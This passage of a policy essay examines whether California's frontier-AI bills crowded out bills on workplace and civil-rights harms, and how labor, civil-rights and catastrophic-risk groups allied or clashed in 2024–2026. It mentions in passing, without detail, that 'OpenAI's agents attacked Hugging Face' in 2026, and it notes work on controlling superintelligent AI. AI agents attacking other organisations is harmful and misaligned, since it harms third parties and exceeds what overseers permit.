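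AB 1831 also had sponsors who supported frontier bills. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1831* (2024) lists SAG-AFTRA, Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute among the bill's sponsors. SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 that same month, and the other two organizations supported SB 53 a year later. None of them had to drop a bill on present harms to support a frontier bill.

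The two election laws lasted less than a year. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. The rulings were a loss for people worried about misinformation, but they had nothing to do with how much time the Legislature had spent on SB 1047.

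The objection is stronger for discrimination. AB 2930, the only bill on Wiener's list that dealt with it, failed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced it, had proposed a bill on the same subject in 2023, AB 331, which also did not pass. She tried again in 2025 with AB 1018. AB 331 ran into trouble before SB 1047 existed, so these bills probably faced some other problem, though SB 1047 could still have made things worse.

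SB 1047 seems unlikely to have taken much of the Legislature's time away from other bills. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists it as one of 35 measures under artificial intelligence, on subjects that include robocalls, health insurance, court filings and schools. Another, AB 3058, proposed a pilot program to pay people whose jobs AI or automation had replaced, so legislators had at least considered job loss, for which Wiener listed nothing.

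A count of bills doesn't capture every kind of displacement. It misses bills that nobody introduced because an advocate was busy elsewhere, and it gives a narrow bill the same weight as a broad one. SB 1047 also received far more press coverage than most of the other 34, which may have hurt those bills even if it didn't keep them from getting a hearing.

### Labor's workplace bills

The case for displacement is stronger in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier bill, on September 29. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", labor's main bill on how employers use AI. If a governor will sign only a limited amount of AI regulation each year, SB 53 may have brought Newsom to that limit.

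SB 7 was about software that schedules, scores, disciplines and fires workers. EFF's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) reproduces a letter to Newsom in which supporters described Amazon delivery drivers who said they had lost their jobs over traffic jams and locked apartment buildings, and nurses whom gig companies had cut off for missing shifts when they were sick. The bill would have required employers to tell workers before introducing such systems, have a person review any firing or discipline, and let workers see the data.

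SB 7 was a civil-rights bill as well as a labor bill. Supporters cited a 2024 survey in which 63 percent of Black workers and 52 percent of Latino workers reported automated management, compared with 35 percent of white workers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* includes these figures and an industry estimate that the bill would cost California businesses more than $1 billion a year even if only a fraction of employees used their rights under it to appeal and to see their data.

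Newsom did not mention SB 53 or any other AI bill in his message vetoing SB 7. He said he shared the concern about unregulated software, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought employers should be free to reward workers based on customer ratings, which the bill would have restricted. CalChamber (2025) thanked him for listening to "a broad, diverse coalition".

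There is other evidence that he meant what he wrote. Most of SB 53's duties fell on a few very large developers, and the bill had nine registered opponents. SB 7 applied to nearly every employer in the state, including local governments, and about 50 organizations opposed it, among them hospitals, grocers, winegrape growers and counties. SB 7 would have been hard to sign even in a year with no frontier legislation.

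The next year's bill is stronger evidence. Senator Jerry McNerney, who had carried SB 7, returned with SB 947. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the new bill did not require employers to warn workers in advance or to tell job applicants about the software. The version before the Senate in May still limited the use of customer ratings, but those limits were gone by June. The bill kept the rule that mattered most to the unions: an employer that relies mainly on software to fire or discipline someone must have a person investigate, and can't use the software's result if the investigation doesn't support it.

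Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, after its author removed the provisions he had objected to. The law takes effect in July 2027. His objections to those provisions explain this sequence much better than a shortage of political attention would.

He signed four other workplace bills the same day, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) described in its announcement:

- SB 951 makes employers give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring.
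- AB 1883 bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1979 keeps clinical decisions in the hands of licensed health professionals.

Earlier that month he had signed bills that stop the California State University from replacing faculty with AI and require businesses to provide a human customer-service representative within 15 minutes of a request. Several of these laws contain measures the AI Now Institute had wanted in 2023, including limits on emotion-reading software and automated firing.

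The timing of the workplace bills counts against the claim that attention to catastrophic risk reliably crowds out attention to present harms. Concern about catastrophe reached its highest level yet in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On September 18, Newsom ordered his agencies to write stronger rules for frontier models, and twelve days later he signed the workplace bills.

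The alarm about frontier models did not necessarily help labor. Unions had narrower bills and a new argument, the layoffs. The federation told the Assembly that companies had attributed nearly 72,000 job cuts to AI since 2023, 55,000 of them in 2025, and that the payments company Block had laid off 4,000 people, about 40 percent of its staff, explicitly to automate their work. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO said the bills had also survived "a massive corporate lobbying campaign".

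The bills on present harms might have been stronger without competition from frontier legislation, but the record suggests that employers weakened them. The spring version of AB 1883 included bans on facial recognition and on software that identifies people by their walk. Business groups objected that employers use such tools to detect theft or to find out who is in a building during an emergency, according to an April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) describes a final version centered on emotions and neural data. In August, amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee also removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

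Several organizations that opposed the workplace bills, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, had also fought SB 53 or demanded changes to it. Unions and catastrophic-risk groups faced many of the same lobbyists, and that seems a more important fact about their bills than any rivalry between them.

By 2026, labor was also using some of the same language. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) quotes the federation's coalition, which called AI "an existential threat to human workers, government revenue, and society" in its letter supporting the bill. The coalition meant mass unemployment, not extinction. But its argument resembled the one for SB 53, that officials can't prepare for a danger when only the companies know its size, so the law should first make the companies disclose it.

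### Whether catastrophic-risk groups helped labor

There is little sign that frontier bills in California came at the expense of bills on present harms. The published support lists for SB 7, SB 947, SB 951 and AB 1883 include dozens of unions, worker centers and privacy groups, but none of the three sponsors of SB 1047 (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action). None of the three signed the letter asking Newsom to sign SB 7 either.

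These lists are incomplete. The June 2026 analysis of SB 947 identifies the labor federation as the bill's sponsor and quotes a letter from the federation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and TechEquity Action, but its list of five supporters omits all three. A catastrophic-risk group could also have lobbied a legislator without appearing on any list. Still, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) has a much longer list from May, and no catastrophic-risk groups appear on that one either.

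Most of the help went from present-harm advocates to frontier bills. The state labor federation and SEIU California supported SB 53 while they were campaigning for SB 7. TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy supported SB 53 and, a year later, SB 947. Some help went in the other direction. Wiener voted for SB 947 in committee in April 2026, and at the federal level the Future of Life Institute signed the AFL-CIO's letter on workers.

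A group that doesn't help with bills on present harms has not necessarily diverted effort from them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund would probably not have worked on software used to fire workers even if there had been no SB 1047, because that was never its subject. Encode's main campaigns, however, shifted from biased algorithms to frontier bills, so its members' time may have moved from one cause to the other, though it said in 2024 that it was still working on present harms. Without its budgets and staff records, nobody outside the organization can tell how much work on bias it gave up, or whether new donors paid for its work on frontier bills.

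The answer is clearer for labor. The state federation wrote some letters in support of SB 53 and perhaps used up some favors, but this did not stop it from getting its own bills passed.

Most individual unions put their effort into those bills and left frontier legislation to others. The Teamsters co-sponsored SB 7, and the nurses, teachers, school employees and communications workers all supported it, but the only labor groups on the committee's list of SB 53 supporters were the federation, SEIU and the Iron Workers. The unions were dividing the work more than disagreeing, since none of them registered opposition to SB 53.

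Data centers could have caused a sharper split among unions, because construction unions gain jobs from building them while other unions worry about what the computers inside will do. This difference doesn't appear to have affected the California frontier bills. The Iron Workers, a construction union, supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, neither of which restricted building data centers. In 2026 the State Building and Construction Trades Council joined the federation in supporting SB 951.

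### The national civil-rights groups and AI Now

The Leadership Conference, the NAACP, the ACLU, the AI Now Institute and Color of Change, an online racial-justice organization, did not sign the September 2026 letter asking the Senate for mandatory standards for frontier models. None of the five registered opposition to SB 53. A missing signature doesn't show that a group opposes a bill, which means asking legislators to reject it, or that it is neutral, which means telling them it takes no side. It also doesn't show that the group was silent, because a group can make its case in a meeting or in a letter of its own.

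The same five organizations are missing from SB 7's list of supporters and from the letter urging Newsom to sign it. SB 7 was aimed at biased and unaccountable software, the kind of harm that most concerns them, so their absence probably doesn't mean they didn't care about it. National organizations may leave a state bill to groups in that state. The San Diego Black Workers Center and a local chapter of the Coalition of Black Trade Unionists both supported SB 7. An organization's absence from a list of supporters is therefore weak evidence of its views on a bill, including a bill on pathogens.

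The letters these groups did sign are better evidence of their priorities. In its July 2026 letter to House Democrats, the Leadership Conference asked for an AI law built on civil rights, which puts discrimination first without rejecting frontier rules. In 2025 it had also signed the broad letter against preemption, which covered biological weapons as well as biased software. The NAACP and the ACLU joined the Leadership Conference's separate letter, which was only about discrimination. That letter shows what its signers were defending in the preemption fight, but it didn't take a position on a frontier bill.

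AI Now came closer to making this objection when it signed the June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act, which contained frontier rules. The signatories openly opposed the act, but mainly because of its ban on state laws. AI Now's 2023 criticisms of audits and licensing would apply to much of what frontier bills require. An advocate who holds those views could reasonably regard SB 53 as a poor use of a legislature's time, though this is inferred from what AI Now said about other proposals.

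Present-harm groups have more reason to worry that frontier bills will displace theirs in Congress than in California. California's legislature considers dozens of AI bills every year, so a group that loses in one session can return in the next, as labor did with SB 7. Congress rarely passes a major technology law. When the Senate talks stalled in late September 2026, Congress had enacted neither a frontier law nor the civil-rights law the Leadership Conference wanted. If it eventually passes only a frontier law, the civil-rights law could wait for years.

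## Arguments for and against a lasting alliance

Bills on present harms could be combined with a frontier bill so that they don't have to wait behind it. Rob Wiblin, a host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, which has ties to effective altruism, raised this idea on X after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He asked whether people worried about extinction should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill" that would contain SB 1047 along with rules on disinformation, AI ethics, the safety of current systems and the concerns of unions and actors. The popular fronts of the 1930s were alliances of communists, socialists and liberals against fascism. Other people answered Wiblin's question, though he did not answer it himself.

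### The exchange after the veto

In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball quoted Wiblin's post. He admitted that a popular front "could even work", since the public disliked AI and politicians were eager to regulate it. But he objected to what it would do to catastrophic-risk advocates, whom he saw as friends of science and technology who were generally wary of state intervention. If they joined forces with people who simply disliked AI, he warned, AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause".

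Ball also disliked the laws he expected from such an alliance. Present-harm advocates often want rules on how people use AI, such as requiring a business to write an assessment before it lets software make a high-stakes decision. Ball argued that legislators define "high stakes" so broadly that it covers practically everything valuable, and that businesses would have to file paperwork whenever they tried something new with a computer. His objection is to the laws themselves, so it counts against the alliance only if catastrophic-risk groups would help to pass them.

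Instead, he proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on subjects such as audits, whistleblowers and transparency. He thought the original contained too much for the public to examine properly. People had argued about liability and barely discussed a requirement that data centers check who their customers were.

Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that Ball's offer was a poor one. Supporters had already weakened SB 1047, and in his view the big companies had ignored the concessions and lied about what was in the bill. He wanted Ball to show that some opponents would accept a slightly weaker version. Otherwise, he said, catastrophic-risk advocates should compare Ball's deal with whatever the socialists offered and take the better one. He argued that allies don't have to agree on everything, since the United States had stayed capitalist after fighting the Nazis alongside socialists.

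SB 53 partly met Alexander's challenge. It was weaker than SB 1047, and at least one important opponent of the earlier bill, Newsom, accepted it. But labor and child-safety groups also supported SB 53, so California got something close to Ball's modest program with help from the kind of alliance Ball had warned against.

### What changed on the left

Alexander wrote that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never accept such an alliance. Socialists had accused people like him of being stooges who talked up the dangers of AI to advertise it. He had taken this as just an insult, but now wondered whether this distrust had been "their real barrier to working with us". In his view, the fight over SB 1047, which OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed, had shown that catastrophic-risk advocates would stand up to large companies.

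Alexander's evidence came from two socialist magazines. In a *Jacobin* cover story, Garrison Lovely had described a conflict between trillion-dollar companies that wanted AI to be powerful and profitable and civil-society groups that wanted it to reflect other values. "In short, it's capitalism versus humanity," he concluded. But the story appeared about eight months before the veto, so it is poor evidence that the fight over the bill changed anyone's mind. Alexander pointed out that Lovely was an effective altruist as well as a socialist, but he thought it significant that *Jacobin* had published the story at all.

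In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely warned socialists that they were "ceding their seat at the table" by not taking future systems seriously. He also connected job loss with loss of control. Companies had a strong reason to build a machine that could do any human job, because it would need no wages and could not join a union, and many researchers expected such a machine to lead quickly to systems far more powerful than people. A union and a catastrophic-risk group could therefore object to the same project for different reasons.

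In Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Lovely and the magazine's editor, Nathan Robinson, compared AI companies to polluters, which keep the profits and leave everyone else with the risks. Lovely's example was an OpenAI team meant to work out within four years how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, reportedly never delivered it, and disbanded the team after a year. But Lovely thought competition between countries could be even more dangerous than the profit motive, which means that stricter control of companies would solve only part of the problem.

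Robinson's change of mind is the clearest of these cases, but it doesn't fit Alexander's explanation well. In an essay that Alexander quoted, Robinson wrote that he used to dismiss most claims about AI as hype, partly because some of the same people had oversold cryptocurrency. He changed his mind after using the tools and finding them "actually very powerful". He could have reached that judgment about the technology whatever catastrophic-risk advocates did in Sacramento.

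After the veto, the left's case for SB 1047 was mostly about holding companies responsible. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argued that the industry opposed the bill because it did not want to be liable for harm its models caused. Nicole Gill, the director of Accountable Tech, said in the group's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* that AI tools were already threatening "democracy, civil rights, and the environment" and might also cause catastrophic harms. Someone who thinks companies should be liable for the harm they cause has little reason to exempt either present or catastrophic harms.

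Much of the left doubted that AI was powerful. In early 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans's *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, quoted *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, all of which described language models as machines that predict or rearrange text without understanding it. Readers who accept this have little reason to want a law about AI-made pathogens. The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that the left was succeeding, citing strikes, campaigns against data centers and bills like California's No Robo Bosses Act. Both writers could be right, since a union can win rules on automated firing without having an opinion about superintelligence.

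Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, which leads a California coalition of more than 40 labor, civil-rights, consumer and other groups. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly agreed with Kagan-Kans. She argued that progressives could set aside whether human-level AI was close, because AI was already changing society and they needed a political program for it. She had recently attended a Future of Life Institute conference in New Orleans, where she met religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children AI had hurt or killed. She had never met 97 percent of the people there before, but found them "remarkably aligned". Together they wrote a Pro-Human AI Declaration about both corporate power and the protection of families. Bracy thought it could be the foundation of a movement, though it was not yet a political statement.

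### Reasons for present-harm groups to be careful

Bracy wrote that progressive groups had less money than AI-safety groups, their potential allies, which "seem to save their harshest critiques for us". The difference in funding may grow. In mid-2026, Anton Leicht predicted in *The Flood* that employees of the leading AI companies would soon become very rich as their employers went public, and that many would spend money on safety politics. A union that accepted some of that money would be relying on fortunes made at the companies it wanted to regulate.

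The two groups have also supported rival candidates, and a left-wing group's ally on AI could be its opponent on rent, health care or wages. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam, whom Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Foushee's backers included a super PAC led by Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. In San Francisco, Wiener ran for Pelosi's seat in Congress against a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist.

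Some catastrophic-risk advocates openly treat present harms as a way to reach people. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, said that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wanted "an army of surrogates who are regular people". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Canadian legislators that he would start with child safety because it was "winnable right now" and add other safety standards later, according to openparliament.ca. Parents might worry that such allies would leave after the first law passed, but under Tegmark's plan that law would be the one on child safety, so they would lose little if he moved on. A union would take a greater risk if it supported a frontier bill now in return for help later.

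Each side also fears that its concerns would come last in a joint program. Transformer cited a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, so a mass campaign would probably be about jobs and children. But far fewer people draft a bill, and organizations focused on catastrophic risk helped write both California frontier bills. Present-harm groups could end up providing most of a bill's public support while having little influence on its text.

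The same tension appeared at a British march in February 2026 that PauseAI organized with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who worries about extinction, attended and disliked the march's "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood. He also felt that Pull the Plug wasn't really cooperating. Conversely, Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about human survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

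Allies can damage each other's reputations, too. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. That summer, Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) argued that American intelligence documents were exaggerating the threat of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centers. A neighborhood group that opposes a data center has a practical reason to avoid associating with anyone who might make that label more believable.

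### Trading favors or sharing beliefs

Political scientists call it logrolling when groups trade support for each other's demands. A union might back a frontier bill, for example, if a catastrophic-risk group backed a bill on automated firing. Neither would have to care about the other's cause. But one bill usually passes first, and the group that wanted it can then stop supporting the other. An omnibus bill prevents this because both demands pass or fail together. That is a strong argument for Wiblin's idea, since Ball's separate bills would bring the problem back.

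In the 1980s, the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the concept of an advocacy coalition, a set of groups that share basic beliefs about a policy and act together over years. The groups can disagree about details, such as the size of a penalty, without the coalition breaking up.

| | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logrolling | A group leaves once it has what it wanted, unless it expects to need another favor | A group leaves if its partners can no longer deliver |
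| Advocacy coalition | Groups stay to defend the law and to seek stronger ones | Groups stay and try again |

Child-safety groups have behaved most like members of an advocacy coalition. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us stayed after SB 53 passed and signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate. The labor groups are harder to classify. The state federation, SEIU and the Iron Workers came back after the SB 1047 veto, as coalition members would, but no union signed the Senate letter. Logrolling doesn't fit them well either, because none of SB 1047's sponsors is on record backing labor's workplace bills in return. SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her behaved least like coalition members, because they did not return for SB 53.

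These groups may share the belief that AI companies should not be left to make their own rules, but a full advocacy coalition needs broader agreement. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes building on a similar point of agreement, concern about concentrated power. Such agreement could hold an alliance together against the companies, but the groups could still disagree about which laws to give up when legislators offer a deal.

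### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, before many people had tried to build a mass movement for AI safety, Leicht argued against one in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argued that good safety policy changes with the technology, while a movement's members tend to see a change of demands as betrayal. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, for example, would already have been out of date. Road-safety campaigners can point to fewer deaths when they move from seatbelts to speed limits, but no one can see a fall in the risk of extinction. He expected simpler causes, such as jobs or dislike of corporations, to take over the movement. He preferred separate organizations for particular constituencies, modeled on Encode, which had combined its work for young people with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

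By mid-2026, Leicht thought the existing alliance had become a trap. Americans for Responsible Innovation had run advertisements against Lori Trahan over the Great American AI Act, linking preemption to murders and school shootings but not mentioning the draft's safety rules. Leicht argued that the alliance was good at blocking preemption, but that most of its members would never give up state laws for narrow safety rules, so catastrophic-risk groups could not make that trade either. He admitted that the draft would probably have failed anyway. If the catastrophic-risk groups had accepted the deal, unions and parents would have had good reason to feel used.

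Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, took the opposite view in Transformer's article on "normies". McCoy argued that catastrophic-risk advocates could never match the industry's money and influence on their own, and that Congress would listen to whichever organized groups turned up. Leicht worried that existential risk would get lost in an "omnicause", but if the public already ranks it last, advocates who stay separate may not get it into a bill either.

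Ball and Wiblin returned to the subject on 80,000 Hours in December 2025, after Ball had spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He said that when AI-safety advocates and progressives met during the Biden years, they "ended up hating each other in many ways". He thought people who feared AI doom fit better on the right. To persuade Democrats, he said, they had to make one argument to the teachers' union and another to civil-rights advocates, whereas right-wing populists already believed that technology companies were powerful and dangerous.

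Yet Ball also wanted catastrophic-risk advocates to work more on present harms, especially child safety. He cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. He argued that protecting children and preventing biological attacks require much of the same work, so companies that got better at one would get better at the other. In his view, both involve monitoring how people use a model, setting clear limits, making those limits hard to evade and deciding when to alert a person.

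Wiblin, who had asked about an omnibus bill in 2024, this time gave one of the better arguments against such a bill. He said it was "very hard to have one legislative instrument deal with both", because the two dangers probably needed very different rules and lawmakers might treat one too strictly and the other too lightly. Ball answered that new laws might not be necessary, since OpenAI was adding parental controls and AI companies, unlike social media companies, could be sued. He recommended shared technical work but still did not support a popular front.

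No legislator appears to have introduced the bill Wiblin described. The Great American AI Act also covered several subjects, but it included preemption, which unions opposed. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez came closer in March 2026 with a bill to ban the construction of data centers "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". Understanding AI suggested that the ban could give leverage to advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights, but one forecaster put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero". Even if it passed, these groups would still face the hardest bargaining, over what the comprehensive law should say.
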